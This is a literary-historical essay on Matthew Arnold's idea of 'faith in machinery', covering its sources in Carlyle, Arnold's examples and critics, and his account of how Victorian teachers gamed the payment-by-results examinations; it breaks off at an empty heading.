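# Matthew Arnold's "Faith in Machinery" and the Worship of Proxies

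## What Arnold meant by "faith in machinery"

In *Culture and Anarchy* (1869), Matthew Arnold used "faith in machinery" to mean prizing useful things as though they were good in themselves, a habit he thought the English had worse than anyone. He counted as machinery anything whose value lies in serving some further end, including wealth, population, churches and political liberty as well as coal and railways.

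Arnold (1822–1888), the son of Rugby School's headmaster Thomas Arnold, made his name as a poet. He had written most of his major poetry by 1853. After Oxford elected him Professor of Poetry in 1857, he turned more and more to prose, first on literature and then on religion and society. He earned his living as an inspector of schools, a job he took in 1851 and held for thirty-five years.

The book began as an Oxford lecture of June 1867, "Culture and Its Enemies". The *Cornhill Magazine* printed it that summer, then published a series of sequels called "Anarchy and Authority", in which Arnold answered his critics as they appeared. He collected the essays in 1869 and added a long preface. The essays respond throughout to the politics of those years. In July 1866 the government tried to ban a meeting on voting rights in Hyde Park, but a crowd knocked down the fences and went in. Logan's *On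 Culture* (2012) puts the crowd at 200,000. A year later Parliament passed the Second Reform Act, which, as Carlisle explains in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867*, gave the vote to large numbers of working-class men by setting a new financial qualification. Liberal speakers meanwhile pointed to the country's railways and trade as proof of its success. John Bright, one of the most famous of these speakers, had sneered at people who talk about "what they call culture", by which he took them to mean a smattering of Greek and Latin. Arnold, who also considered himself a liberal, opens with Bright's remark.

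### Perfection as the end

Arnold replies by defining culture as the study and pursuit of perfection, which he says has two motives. One is curiosity, the wish to see things as they are. The other, which he ranks higher, is the wish to leave the world better, and he takes its motto from Thomas Wilson, an eighteenth-century bishop: "To make reason and the will of God prevail!" The wish to do good needs curiosity because people eager to help tend to start before they have worked out what would help. Arnold says that acting and founding institutions does little good if people do not know what they ought to do and to found.

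Arnold describes perfection as inward, general and harmonious. It is inward because it is a condition of mind and spirit, not of outward circumstances, and it is a continuing growth that nobody finishes. It is general because people belong to one whole, and anyone who tries to perfect himself alone ends up stunted. It is harmonious because all the powers that give human nature its beauty and worth grow together, none at the expense of the rest. Arnold sets an English habit against each of these qualities. Material civilisation works against inwardness, the maxim "every man for himself" against generality, and an inability to see more than one side of a thing against harmony.

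Because Arnold demands harmony, a person can go wrong even by pursuing something that really is part of the end. His usual example is the Nonconformists, the Protestants outside the Church of England. He admired their moral seriousness but thought they had developed "one side of their humanity at the expense of all others". Mistaking a part for the whole is a different error from mistaking a means for an end, but Arnold tends not to separate them. When he says that the English overrate their religious organisations, he complains that these bodies hold a narrow idea of perfection, yet he calls this "overvaluing machinery".

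### The two charges

The central passage, on pages 14 to 21 of the first edition, moves from the account of perfection to its main obstacle. Arnold makes two separate accusations in one sentence. The English trust in machinery that is "absurdly disproportioned to the end" it ought to serve, and they trust in it "as if it had a value in and for itself". He then asks six short questions of the same pattern, beginning with "what is freedom but machinery?" and continuing through population, coal, railroads, wealth and religious organisations. Arnold says almost everyone in England speaks of these things as precious ends.

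Disproportion is an error about how well a means works. Suppose someone wants his countrymen to be wiser and believes that giving them the vote will do it. His end is good, but he expects too much of the means, and he could learn this by watching what happens once they can vote. Treating machinery as valuable in itself is an error about what is worth having, and evidence of how well the machinery works does not correct it. A railway may run exactly as its builders hoped, but on Arnold's view the man who thinks a nation great because it has railways is still wrong, and perhaps harder to persuade.

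So a person can commit either error without the other. Arnold seems to have thought that valuing machinery for itself was the more basic error, since he says the English put their faith "often" in machinery that is unequal to its purpose, "but always" in machinery as a thing with a value of its own. He does not explain how the errors are connected, but someone who has stopped asking what a thing is for has no reason to check whether it does the job well.

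Arnold was aware that everybody already knew money is a means. He wanted his readers to go beyond saying so "as a matter of words" and "really to perceive and feel that it is so". The belief he attacks shows in what people boast about and give their lives to, and they can hold it even while agreeing that wealth is not everything.

Things Arnold calls "machinery" can still have value. He grants that bodily health has a more real value than wealth or population, but only because it is more closely connected to a perfect spiritual condition. If people separate health from that condition and pursue it for its own sake, the pursuit becomes the same kind of worship. The preface gives the general rule that only the climb towards perfection is always binding, and the machinery by which a person makes the climb "varies in value according as it helps him to do it".

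Arnold gives no argument that freedom, for example, could not be both a means to something better and a good thing to have. He phrases each question so that the answer seems to be "nothing", which makes this gap easy to miss. The passage shows only that praise of a thing is incomplete until someone has said what the thing is good for.

The central passage describes means that have become sacred, and the preface explains how this can happen, through a short history of the campaign to separate church and state. By Arnold's account, the Nonconformists first wanted the state to establish their own form of church government. They lost, saw a rival form established, and fell back on demanding, "as a mere second-best", that the state treat all churches alike. Through long repetition, this demand came to seem fair, then righteous, then the only righteous course, and finally "necessary to salvation".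 Arnold was a partisan in that quarrel, and a Nonconformist would have told the story differently. But the mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require stupidity or bad faith from anyone. People defend a compromise with reasons of principle, and after a generation they remember only the reasons.

### Why he offered no rival plan

Readers of the essays kept assuming that Arnold had a hidden scheme, and he spends much of the preface trying to correct them. He had written earlier that English literature suffered from having no central authority on taste like the French Academy. People concluded that he wanted an English Academy, though he had expressly said he did not. Arnold took their mistake as a symptom of faith in machinery, because people who worship machinery respond to a criticism by looking for the institution they assume the critic wants to set up.

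Arnold had a reason beyond modesty for opposing an English Academy. The faults that had kept the English from founding one, among them a dislike of authority and a lack of "intellectual conscience", would also be present in its founders and would keep it from correcting anything. He jokingly imagines an Academy made up of Gladstone, the Bishop of Oxford and everyone else who was influential and distinguished, until the public grows sick of them and the journalist G. A. Sala bursts in. The joke rests on a serious argument that if the trouble lies in how people think, they will carry it into any body they set up to cure it.

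Arnold says the aim of culture is to turn "a free and fresh stream of thought" on the question at hand, not to help "some rival fetish" win. Replacing one object of worship with another would leave the habit of worship unchanged.

In the same preface, Arnold still argues at length that the state should establish a Presbyterian or Congregational church beside the Anglican one, but he claims he could give up the plan. "We are fond stickers to no machinery, not even our own," he writes, and he allows that people might reach perfection with free churches as well as with established ones. Readers of his dozens of pages in praise of establishments may doubt that he held the preference so lightly. Even so, the principle is clear enough that people should choose the machinery that seems most likely to help and keep checking whether it does.

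Arnold did not want to abolish machinery. He thought that fanatics see the harm people do themselves by believing blindly in wealth, sport or a party, and try to stop these pursuits by force. He considered the rush for wealth necessary because it was creating the material comfort that later generations would need. But he also thought that the people caught up in it were sacrificing their own development, and that someone ought to keep criticising the movement in case it should "last after it has served its purpose".

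Arnold did not want culture itself to become one more possession. Many bookish people fail to bring fresh thought to their stock notions, but a man who reads only his letters and the newspapers has culture, Arnold says, if he manages to do so.

Jane Garnett, a historian who edited the book for the Oxford World's Classics series, bases her reading on this side of it. In her view, the "anarchy" of the title lay in a lack of critical reflection, which led people to confuse means with ends and to prefer the simple and dogmatic to the complex. Culture was therefore "a habit of mind, rather than a subject area". Logan takes the title more literally and says that the violence at Hyde Park represents the anarchy. The riot mattered to Arnold, but Garnett's reading better explains why he spends so many pages on manufacturers, editors and chapel-goers who had never rioted.

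### Carlyle's word

The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle used "machinery" in this sense forty years before Arnold. His *Signs of the Times* (1829) called the period the "Age of Machinery, in every outward and inward sense of that word". Carlyle starts with looms and steamships but soon moves on to institutions, counting schools run on patent systems and the Bible Society as machines. Anyone with a truth to tell, he says, must now call a public meeting, appoint committees and eat a public dinner first. He also includes royal academies of art, which he sees as substitutes for the Raphaels and Mozarts the age has failed to produce. He complains that people hope and struggle "Not for internal perfection, but for external combinations and arrangements", and he speaks repeatedly of their faith in "Mechanism".

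The resemblance is plain, but Arnold does not mention Carlyle in the central passage, so the case that he drew on Carlyle rests on his reading and vocabulary. DeLaura (1964), in *Arnold and Carlyle*, counts *Signs of the Times* among the essays that became major influences on Arnold's poetry and criticism. He also finds strong overtones of Carlyle in the words "machinery" and "perfection", which Arnold was already using in an earlier essay, "Democracy". On Arnold's silence about Carlyle, Farrell's *Matthew Arnold* shows that his admiration soured quickly. Carlyle was "the beloved man" early in 1848, but by September 1849 Arnold had put him among the "moral desperadoes" of the age. Farrell thinks Arnold may even have tried to hide how much he had taken from him.

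Arnold took from Carlyle the extended sense of "machinery", the language of faith and worship that goes with it, and the contrast between inward growth and outward arrangement. Farrell also traces the picture of means prevailing over ends to Carlyle. That seems right, though Carlyle's main objection in *Signs of the Times* is that an age that excels at "adapting means to ends" applies this method where it cannot work. He says that no guild made Homer a poet and no well-arranged system spread Christianity. This is close to Arnold's charge of disproportion. Carlyle also makes Arnold's other charge, that people value the means for its own sake ("Our true Deity is Mechanism"), but Arnold made it central.

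Arnold also made the list longer, and he and Carlyle disagree about freedom. Carlyle calls it something "without which indeed all spiritual life is impossible", whereas Arnold names it first among his examples of machinery.

Carlyle and Arnold differ most over the cure. Carlyle opposed Mechanism with the forces he called dynamical, such as love, fear, religion and wonder, and he wanted people to recover their wonder. He had little patience with argument, and he believed that one person with a new spiritual truth was stronger than all the people who lacked it. He warned that too much inwardness breeds superstition and fanaticism, and that a sound life needs both sides, but he concluded that the only solid reformation is the one that each person "begins and perfects on himself". Arnold wanted people to rethink together what they were doing. Farrell lists what Arnold rejected in Carlyle, including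 the hero-worship and the contempt for art, and finds that Arnold trusted instead in intelligence, moral clarity and the sense of beauty.

### Later names for related errors

Arnold complained of politicians who taught a man to value himself on "the number of the railroads he has constructed". This comes close to the idea that people fall for such things because they can count them, but Arnold never argued that. He also had no word for a proxy, which is something people pursue or measure in place of what they want because it is easier to see, count or obtain. A lost purpose is an activity that continues after the goal that justified it has stopped guiding it. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

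## Arnold's examples, from coal to free trade, and his critics

Arnold's case that the English mistake means for ends rests mostly on examples, which he took from newspapers, speeches and conversation. In each one, somebody treats a thing England has in abundance as proof that the country is great or happy, and Arnold replies with a question meant to challenge that inference. The questions vary in quality, and most of them show only that the thing is not enough to make a country great or happy. With free trade he goes further and tries to show that pursuing a means does damage.

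### Coal, wealth and large families

In the 1860s many people worried that Britain's coal might run out. Arnold had heard them say that coal was the real basis of national greatness, which would end when the coal did. He defines greatness as "a spiritual condition worthy to excite love, interest, and admiration." He then asks which England people would admire more a hundred years later if the sea swallowed the country tomorrow, that of the last twenty years or that of Elizabeth I, which had hardly developed its coal.

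If the answer is Elizabeth's England, a country can be great without much coal. But Arnold's opponents had called coal the basis of greatness. That is a claim about causes, and it already treats coal as a means. By the end of the passage, he describes them as talking as if coal and iron constituted greatness. Some no doubt did think so, but a person can also fear for the coal supply because he knows how many livelihoods depend on it.

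The answer is less obvious than Arnold assumed. The twenty years he was dismissing produced *David Copperfield*, *On the Origin of Species* and the early novels of George Eliot, which people greatly admired a century later. He also measures greatness by the admiration of posterity, which favours an age that left good plays over one that built good sewers. This is an odd measure for him to choose, because he calls such admiration the "outward proof" of an inward condition, which makes it a proxy.

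Arnold says that nine Englishmen out of ten believe their riches prove their greatness and welfare. He calls those who believe it most, and give their lives to getting rich, Philistines, his name for the self-satisfied middle class. He tells his readers to look closely at these people's manners, reading, pleasures and tones of voice, and asks whether any amount of wealth would be worth having if one had to become just like them. The test is snobbish, and it works only on a reader who already finds such people dreary. It also ties having wealth to becoming like them, though plenty of people have money without living for it. That condition is fair for someone deciding whether to live for money, however, because the kind of person he would become is one of the consequences of his choice.

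Arnold mocks the pride in population. He describes people who, having just read *The Times* on the official returns of births and marriages, would talk of large families as if their size were a merit. He imagines one of these fathers appearing before the Great Judge with his twelve children and expecting a place among the sheep "as a matter of right". In the Gospel scene he alludes to, the sheep are the people who fed the hungry and visited the sick, but the father offers only the size of his family.

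Arnold has a better argument about population in the sixth chapter. Religious people liked to quote the psalm that calls a man with many children happy. Arnold replies that the psalm comes from the resettlement of Jerusalem after the Captivity, when the Jews of the city were "a handful, an undermanned garrison" and every child was a blessing. Victorian readers still quoted the verse but had forgotten these circumstances. Even if Arnold has the date wrong, advice that is good in a half-empty city can be bad in an overcrowded one.

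### Free speech and the Camberwell train

J. A. Roebuck, a Radical member of Parliament, liked to prove England's happiness by asking, "May not every man in England say what he likes?" Arnold answers that this is not enough unless what men say is worth saying and "has good in it, and more good than bad". That is a fair reply to Roebuck, who treated a permission as an achievement, but it overlooks part of the purpose of free speech. John Stuart Mill had argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people need free discussion because they cannot tell beforehand which opinions are right, and on that view they must put up with a good deal of rubbish to find out. Arnold's test requires somebody who can already tell good speech from bad.

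Arnold had put the point better the year before in "My Countrymen", an essay for the *Cornhill* that he later reprinted in his satirical book *Friendship's Garland* (1871). In the essay, a group of foreigners tell the narrator what the Continent thinks of England. One of them remarks that freedom, like industry, is "a very good horse to ride", but that one has to ride it somewhere. He says the English think they are sure to be well advised because their newspapers can say what they like. He readily admits that the Continent's censored press has drawbacks, but complains that the English cannot see any in their own system.

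The same foreigner describes a middle-class Londoner who thinks civilisation has reached its highest point because the post goes twelve times a day between Islington and Camberwell, and trains run every quarter of an hour. He does not mind that the trains only take him from an "illiberal, dismal life" in one suburb to the same life in the other, or that the letters bring only news of it.

This is the best of Arnold's short examples, because the service is excellent by any measure a railway company would use, and more trains would not help. Arnold does not praise having few trains either, and his foreigner calls the Swiss, who take hours to get from Berne to Geneva, the opposite extreme. But nobody asks the man from Islington for his view, and he may value the trains, perhaps because he has a sister in Camberwell. The barrister James Fitzjames Stephen, replying in *Mr. Arnold on the Middle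 Classes* (1866), had already scolded Arnold for describing the whole nation as "a parcel of miserable Philistines", and the complaint has some force here.

### Free trade and the East End

Parliament voted in 1846 to end the heavy taxes on imported grain, and Liberals such as Bright, who had helped to lead the campaign, considered this their great achievement. Arnold accepts that it was "clearly right that the poor man should eat untaxed bread". He objects that the Liberals had come to prize the policy for the growth of trade, business and population.

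He contrasts this growth with the extent of poverty, repeating several times that about one person in nineteen was a pauper on poor relief. He also describes what he saw in the East End of London, where his work often took him, including a crowd of children "half-sized, half-fed, half-clothed". He says he carried with him a passage from *The Times* on the district. It described docks, shipyards and small houses that were full of life in brisk times and withered in dull ones, and concluded that nobody was to blame because this was "the result of Nature's simplest laws". The same newspaper had replied to people who wanted to understand how labour and capital were related before going further. It said that "for the most part we settle things first and understand them afterwards".

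Arnold also sets out the free traders' more serious answer. They argued that more people produce more, because contact with one another draws out activities and resources that would otherwise lie idle. They also argued that as people grow more civilised they expect more than the bare necessities, which checks population growth. Arnold says they treat these tendencies as laws that work by themselves. Production may keep pace with population but consist of the wrong things. Since Elizabeth's time silk stockings had become much cheaper and more plentiful, but bread and bacon had not, and a man without bacon could take little comfort in the stockings. Anyone who looked only at total output would miss this, because it counts stockings and food together.

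Arnold means to show that the growth harmed the end, not only that it failed to secure it. He says that the Liberals had used untaxed bread less to feed the existing poor than "to create more poor men to eat it". He argues that factories bring people into existence as surely as parents do, and then cannot always support them. Because he thinks perfection has to include everybody, a policy that increases the number of destitute people takes the country further from it, however well the rest are doing.

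Arnold's evidence does not prove that the growth of trade caused any of the misery he describes. His figure of one pauper in nineteen is for a single date, and he gives no earlier figure to compare it with. When a population grows, the number of paupers can rise while their share of it falls, and Arnold switches between number and share without saying so. The financial crash of 1866 had also thrown many of the East End's shipbuilders out of work, so the late 1860s were a bad time from which to judge twenty years of policy. He seems to have known that his case was uncertain, because he hedges the key claim, writing that the pursuit of wealth "threatens to create for us, if it has not created already" these masses of poor people. His evidence does show that trade could grow alongside great misery, which is enough to refute anyone who offered the growth as proof of welfare. It also made it reasonable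 to suspect that the growth had caused some of the misery.

Arnold's remedy is disappointing, because after blaming a national creed he ends by saying that people should not have more children than they can afford, any more than they should keep horses or pictures they cannot afford. Followers of the economist Thomas Malthus had been saying this for decades, and many of them were free traders. Arnold foresees the objection that everybody already knows this, and answers that people can hardly really know it while the country takes the mere increase of people and factories as proof of prosperity.

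The chapter is also hard to reconcile with what Arnold says about coal. He judges his own age by the condition of its poor, but doesn't apply that test to Elizabeth's England, which he takes as his model of greatness because of its poets. Destitution was so widespread then that Parliament set up a national system of poor relief.

### When a means becomes an end

Arnold has the most trouble keeping health on his list. He grants that it has more real value than wealth, but makes that value depend on its connection with the spirit. He cites Benjamin Franklin, who advised people to eat and drink what suits the body "in reference to the services of the mind". He also cites the Stoic Epictetus, who thought that making a great fuss about exercise, food or riding was the sign of a coarse nature, and that people ought to see to these things "merely by the way".

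One can agree with these writers' warnings against obsession with the body and still think health is good in itself. A man whose toothache stops is better off even if he does nothing nobler as a result. In Plato's *Republic*, a speaker places health among the goods that people welcome both for themselves and for their consequences. Arnold revered the Greeks but does not recognize goods of this kind. He tends to assume that anyone who wants a thing for its own sake has stopped caring about anything higher, but people often want such things and care about higher ones too.

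Mill had gone further in *Utilitarianism* (1861). In the fourth chapter he argues that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he has to explain why they seem to desire other things as well. Money is one of his examples. People first want it only for what it buys, but through long association they come to want the money itself, often more than they want to spend it. Mill says that for these people money has become part of their happiness, and he does not call this a confusion. He explains the love of virtue in the same way, but adds that the love of money may make a person harmful to others, while the love of virtue makes him a blessing to them.

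If Mill is right, wanting a means for its own sake is not in itself a mistake. Someone who takes up running to lose weight, and comes to love running, has lost nothing. It becomes a mistake if he still believes the means brings what he first wanted from it when it no longer does, or if it crowds out other things he would miss on reflection. A miser who has given up his friends for his savings may be making the second mistake. Arnold's opponents were making the first, because they took the nation's wealth as proof of its welfare, and their fondness for wealth did not make it better proof. Mill's argument therefore defends the miser better than it defends the people who boasted of the nation's riches. Arnold does not discuss the argument, and mentions Mill only in passing, along with Comte, as a system-maker whom a cultivated person admires and soon moves on from.

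### The critics of 1867

Arnold's first critics objected more to what he wanted people to pursue than to his attack on machinery. In July 1867 The Spectator's *Mr. Arnold on the Enemies of Culture* agreed with him that freedom and popular power are good only if people use them well. But the reviewer did not believe that anyone gains a beautiful character by trying to have one. "Show an ungainly mind how ungainly it is", he wrote, and its efforts at perfection will only make it worse. He thought people grow in sweetness by doing their duty with their minds on it.

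The reviewer meant duty to God, and he offers little support beyond his own conviction. Still, the objection is awkward for Arnold. If people can reach perfection only while aiming at something else, they must care about some nearer object for its own sake, and Arnold has taught them to distrust that kind of attachment.

Henry Sidgwick, a young Cambridge philosopher, answered the lecture that August in "The Prophet of Culture". He thought Arnold had skimmed over the deepest problem in ethics. Arnold had claimed that nobody can perfect himself alone. Sidgwick replied that a person's own perfection and the good of others often conflict, and that doing the work the world most needs may require a person to give up his own development. Sidgwick had once called a cultivated friend's outlook a "fair-weather theory of life", and the friend answered, "We mean it to be fair weather henceforth."

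This objection applies to perfection itself, the end Arnold proposes, because he had made harmony part of its definition. If a woman has to choose between her own growth and years of nursing the sick, telling her to treat everything else as a means to perfection does not help her, since either course could count as perfection.

Sidgwick also defended the people who look after the machinery. Social action, he says, means losing oneself in "a mass of disagreeable, hard, mechanical details". He compares the reformer with a system to a man who puts up clumsy scaffolding to build a house that mankind needs. Cultivated onlookers despise the scaffolding and occasionally kick over a piece of timber, but when the house is ready they soon spread sweetness and light through the rooms. Sidgwick valued culture, which he called "a fundamentally important part of the human good" in *The Pursuit of Culture*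 (1897), but in 1867 he thought the world needed "fire and strength" even more. Arnold seems to have had the phrase in mind when he wrote in the sixth chapter that sweetness and light make a feudal class drop its habits quietly, whereas fire and strength tear them off.

Frederic Harrison, a lawyer and follower of the French philosopher Auguste Comte, had provoked Arnold earlier in the year by calling the man of culture, in politics, "one of the poorest mortals alive". He followed this in November with a comic dialogue, *Culture* (1867), in which Arminius, the outspoken Prussian of Arnold's own satires, questions a defender of culture about its principles without getting much of an answer. George Eliot wrote to Harrison within a week to say that she felt the force of his criticism, but she disagreed about the word "culture", which she had always taken to mean the highest mental result of past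 and present influences.

Arnold turns the charge into a joke against himself. He opens the sixth chapter by presenting himself as an unpretending writer with no philosophy of "inter-dependent, subordinate, and coherent principles", and he does not go on to offer one.

### Who decides what the end is

Lacking principles to apply, Arnold settles questions by letting his "consciousness play freely" on them, and the results look very like his own opinions. One bill before Parliament would have divided a man's land among his children if he died without a will, instead of giving it all to the eldest son. Arnold consults his consciousness, finds that he has only duties and no rights, and concludes that children have no right to equal shares. Another bill would have let a man marry his dead wife's sister, and its sponsor argued that Leviticus did not forbid it. Arnold asks whether the "Indo-European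 race", which invented the Muses and chivalry, should take its last word about women from a Semitic people. He believed he was bringing fresh thought to a stock notion, but his appeal to race was another stock notion.

Arnold's official answer is that no one person decides what perfection is. Culture draws its idea of perfection from all the voices of human experience, including art, science, poetry, philosophy, history and religion, and in the preface he describes culture as getting to know the best that people have thought and said. He doesn't wish to impose a creed, and wants people to use ideas freely, "to be nourished and not bound by them". But somebody has to pick out the best, and Arnold is clear that ordinary liking will not do it. When *The Times* says that everyone should be free to dress and behave as he likes, Arnold replies that the thing to do is to discover what is really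 beautiful and becoming, "and to get the raw person to like that", which means that someone else makes the discovery, at least at first.

The critic Raymond Williams took up this worry in *Culture and Society* (1958). He accepted that Arnold meant culture to be a process, but he thought the argument turned it into something absolute, and that culture might become one more fetish. One could then tell its admirers what the foreigner said about freedom, that it is a good horse but one has to ride it somewhere.

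Arnold does guard against this. He mocks the followers of Comte and Bentham for wanting a Rabbi whose ideas will stand for perfection, and he admits that a mechanical tendency may be necessary for a time. He makes this allowance for the rush for wealth, which Gladstone had defended on the same ground, for athletic games, which may give future generations a sounder physique, and for Puritanism, free speech and votes for every man. These make up most of his list of fetishes. But he complains that the people who pursue these things are the most eager to seize on the justification, and that they take it as approval of their whole lives.

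The admission saves Arnold from fanaticism, but it gives Bright a good reply. If the country needs trade and votes now, somebody has to work for them now, probably with more zeal than most people can feel for a temporary necessity. Arnold offers no way of telling when a tendency has served its purpose. He also seems untroubled that generations of manufacturers and Puritans miss perfection for the sake of their descendants, though he holds that nobody can reach perfection while leaving others behind.

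Readers can reject Arnold's idea of perfection and still accept some of his examples. A reader has to share many of his tastes to prefer Elizabeth's England to Victoria's, but needs to agree with him much less to see that frequent trains do not make a dismal suburb worth living in. People could tell that the children he saw in the East End were hungry without any theory of perfection.

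## Payment by results in Victorian schools

Under a system known as payment by results, the government from 1862 paid elementary schools in England and Wales largely according to how many children passed a yearly examination in reading, writing and arithmetic. Arnold had to conduct these examinations as part of his job while he was writing *Culture and Anarchy*. He saw the means displace the end, and came to think that schools were learning to get children through the examination instead of teaching them to read. His reports explain how this happened in more detail than he ever gave for the same problem with coal or railways.

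### What the state wanted

Churches and voluntary societies ran the elementary schools, and the state helped fund them. Its yearly grant had grown from £20,000 in 1833 to more than £720,000 in 1859, and the Crimean War had left the government keen to save money. A royal commission under the Duke of Newcastle was set up in 1858 to look into "sound and cheap" schooling for the people. It concluded that the junior classes, which held most of the children, were learning the three Rs badly or not at all.

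The commissioners quoted in *Payment by Educational Results* (Rapple, 1990) argued that a teacher whose income depends on his pupils' learning to read will teach more children to read than one whose income does not. They wanted every child examined, to give teachers "some constant and stringent motive" for doing the most unpleasant and most important part of their work.

Robert Lowe, the Liberal politician in charge of the grants as Vice-President of the Education Department, turned the idea into the Revised Code of May 1862. Until then the department had sent money directly to some 23,000 teachers and apprentices. Lowe instead offered each school's managers a single grant, and teachers had to bargain with the managers for their pay. *Payment by Results* (Rapple, 1994) reports that Lowe told the Commons that schools had been living under "bounties and protection" and would now have "a little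 free trade". He also promised a precise test, so that the public would know what it was getting for its money.

### How a school earned its grant

The Committee of Council on Education set out six standards of work in *The 1862 Revised Code*. For Standard I a child read a story in words of one syllable, wrote letters of the alphabet from dictation and did sums with figures up to ten. For Standards II to V he read from a book the school already used. For Standard VI he read a paragraph from a newspaper, wrote another from dictation and worked a commercial sum. No child could take the same standard twice, even if he had failed it.

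On examination day, the inspector dictated the writing and the sums to the whole school, then called the children up one by one to read. He was to pass any work he would have marked "fair". In arithmetic that meant a correct method and at least one sum without a mistake.

Managers could claim 4 shillings a year for each child in average attendance. They could claim another 8 shillings for each child over six who had attended more than 200 morning or afternoon sessions, but they lost 2s 8d of it for every subject the child failed, so a child who failed all three earned nothing beyond the attendance money. (There were 12 pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound.)

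A hypothetical school has 75 children in average attendance, all over six. Fifty-four have attended often enough to qualify, but four are ill on the day, so the inspector examines fifty. Arnold's *Reports on Elementary Schools 1852–1882* gives the failure rates he recorded for his own district in 1869 as 6 per cent in reading, nearly 8 per cent in writing and 20 per cent in arithmetic. At those rates, about three of the fifty would fail in reading, four in writing and ten in arithmetic.

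| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 75 × 4s | £15 0s 0d |
| Children examined | 50 × 8s | £20 0s 0d |
| Failures | 17 × 2s 8d | −£2 5s 4d |
| Total grant | | £32 14s 8d |

The four sick children cost the school another £1 12s, as much as twelve failures would have done.

A teacher could see from these sums where his effort would earn money. Raising a child from failure to a bare pass in one subject earned 2s 8d. Further lessons for a child who was certain to pass earned nothing, because an excellent paper earned no more than a fair one. Teaching a child who was certain to fail, or whose parents kept him at home too often to qualify, also earned nothing. History and geography lessons earned nothing and took time from arithmetic, where this school lost the most.

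Schools could also earn more by holding clever children back. A pass in Standard VI was worth the same 8 shillings as a pass in Standard I, so a bright child who stayed long enough could earn the school six grants by moving up one standard a year. Entering him straight away for Standard IV would have lost the school three of those grants, or £1 4s.

These incentives affected teachers because managers often paid them a small fixed salary plus all or part of the grant. Rapple based his study on the inspectors' annual reports, which complained of nearly every effect one would expect from such payments. Teachers gave little time to the brightest and weakest pupils, and some schools turned dull children away. Many schools that still taught grammar, geography or history dropped them for two or three months before the inspector came. An inspector named Warburton reported in 1865 that during a scarlatina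 epidemic, managers had brought him children "with throats bandaged and skin peeling" who should have been in bed.

Lowe's department had foreseen some of this. The Committee of Council on Education told inspectors that passes were necessary for the grant but did not guarantee it. Inspectors could cut the grant by between a tenth and a half for such faults as unintelligent teaching or "packing the school for examination", but were to use this power only in serious cases. They had no small penalty for teaching they disliked but did not think scandalous, since even the smallest deduction would have cost the imaginary school about £3 5s, more than it lost for all seventeen failures.

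### Arnold's objections before and after 1862

Arnold attacked the plan in "The Twice-Revised Code", published in *Fraser's Magazine* in March 1862, while Parliament was still debating the plan. He accepted that inspectors had to do some examining, but objected to making the money depend on the three Rs alone. He said inspectors would become "registering clerks" with no time to notice anything else about a school. He compared them to generals whose only duty is to inspect the men's cartouche-boxes, or cartridge pouches. The camp is badly drained, fever threatens and the army is marching the wrong way, but every warning gets the same reply, "inspect the cartouch-boxes!"

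This argument is about where inspectors direct their attention. Cartridges matter to an army, and a general who inspected every box would at least know how many his men had. Arnold's later reports are more damaging, because by then he no longer believed that the examination accurately measured even the three Rs.

Arnold began cautiously. In his report for 1863 he said he had conducted all the new examinations in his district himself to see how they worked. He described the labour of entering three marks for each of 200 children he did not know without putting any in the wrong place. Under the old system an inspector had picked out a few children from each class to read and then questioned the whole class freely, on history and geography as well as the three Rs. Arnold found he could no longer do this properly, because on examination day neither teacher nor children could think of anything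 but the grant. Yet he credited the Code with better reading books, since earlier ones had taught small boys to read with sentences such as "the crocodile is viviparous".

By 1867 Arnold was much gloomier. He had just returned from a second tour of schools on the Continent, and the English ones struck him as lifeless. He thought the dullness was harming the subjects the Code was meant to protect. Language, geography and history were usually the first subjects to interest a child, and most schools had let them decay. He also disagreed with a colleague who believed the Code had at least helped the worst schools. Arnold said those schools were bad because their pupils came irregularly and left early. A child who came back for the examination after two months away would fail however carefully the teacher had taught him, and the school would lose the money.

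The same report contains Arnold's most quoted remark on the subject: "In the game of mechanical contrivances the teachers will in the end beat us." Teachers had already found ways to get children through the examination without their really being able to read, write or do sums.

In his report for 1869 Arnold explained how teachers got children through the inspector's tests. The teacher chose one book at the start of the year, and the children read it over and over until the inspector came. They could then read from it fluently, but not from any other book. The writing test was nearly as easy to prepare for in this way. In Standard III the dictation came from the passage the child had just read aloud, and some of the books for that standard had fewer than fifty pages of prose. Arithmetic was harder to fake, and Arnold thought this was why it had the most failures. Even so, a child who practised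 one type of sum for a year could pass without understanding it. Arnold wrote that the children's reading had been "narrowed and impoverished all the year" for the sake of a result that was itself "an illusion".

Arnold had considered whether an inspector could bring his own book. But the managers would have pointed to the wording of the Code, which specified a book used in the school, and he doubted that the department would have supported the inspector against them.

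Other inspectors saw the same trick. Rapple cites one who in 1869 enjoyed telling a fluent child to shut his book and carry on. The child proudly did so while the teacher looked on in dismay. Some inspectors asked children to read backwards. Teachers also copied down the arithmetic questions and sent them to friends whose schools were still waiting for the inspector. Years later, one teacher said he and his colleagues had thought this quite fair.

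Arnold was less careful with his own statistics. In 1867 he took a rise in the failure rate from 11.9 to 13 per cent as a sign that teaching had got worse. Two years later, when the rate had fallen to 11.3 per cent, he argued that passes proved very little. These arguments are hard to reconcile, and such small changes in one district would be weak evidence even if the examination had been sound. His description of the single book is much better evidence, because it explains how a child could pass and still be unable to read.

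### A measure, a reward and people who adapt

The problem Arnold saw in the schools is closer to Goodhart's law than anything in *Culture and Anarchy*. When an inspector picked a few children at random and heard them read, he could judge a good deal from their fluency, because nobody earned money by drilling every child in one short book. Once every reading mark was worth 2s 8d, teachers had a reason to produce the fluency without the ability, and he could judge much less from it. The people in *Culture and Anarchy* who boast of their country's coal may be wrong about what makes the country great, but their boasting does not make coal a worse guide to anything.

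The teachers also differ from the people Arnold mocks in the book because they did not have to believe anything false. A schoolmaster could know that his pupils could not read and still drill them in the one book, since his family's income depended on it. If anyone had faith in machinery, it was the public. Arnold said more than once that payment by results was just the sort of idea the public would like.

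The department's first remedy was to pay for more subjects. From 1867, schools could earn a little extra if older children passed an additional subject such as geography, grammar or history. Arnold predicted that teachers would learn to beat this examination too, and in 1869 he described the results. Children who had never heard of Paris could recite the length, breadth and square mileage of England. One class knew the period from Caesar's landing to King Egbert in detail, but only one of its pupils had heard of the battle of Waterloo.

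Arnold's proposal was modest. He said that nobody questioned the value of examining each child and rewarding the school for it, but he objected to how much of the money depended on this. He wanted to cut the examination grant from 8 shillings to 6 and add 3 shillings for schools that the inspector judged to be teaching intelligently and broadly enough. The examination would then have accounted for just under half of the maximum grant per child, down from two-thirds. The plan relied on the inspectors' judgment, which Lowe had wanted to check with a more definite test.

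### The case for Lowe

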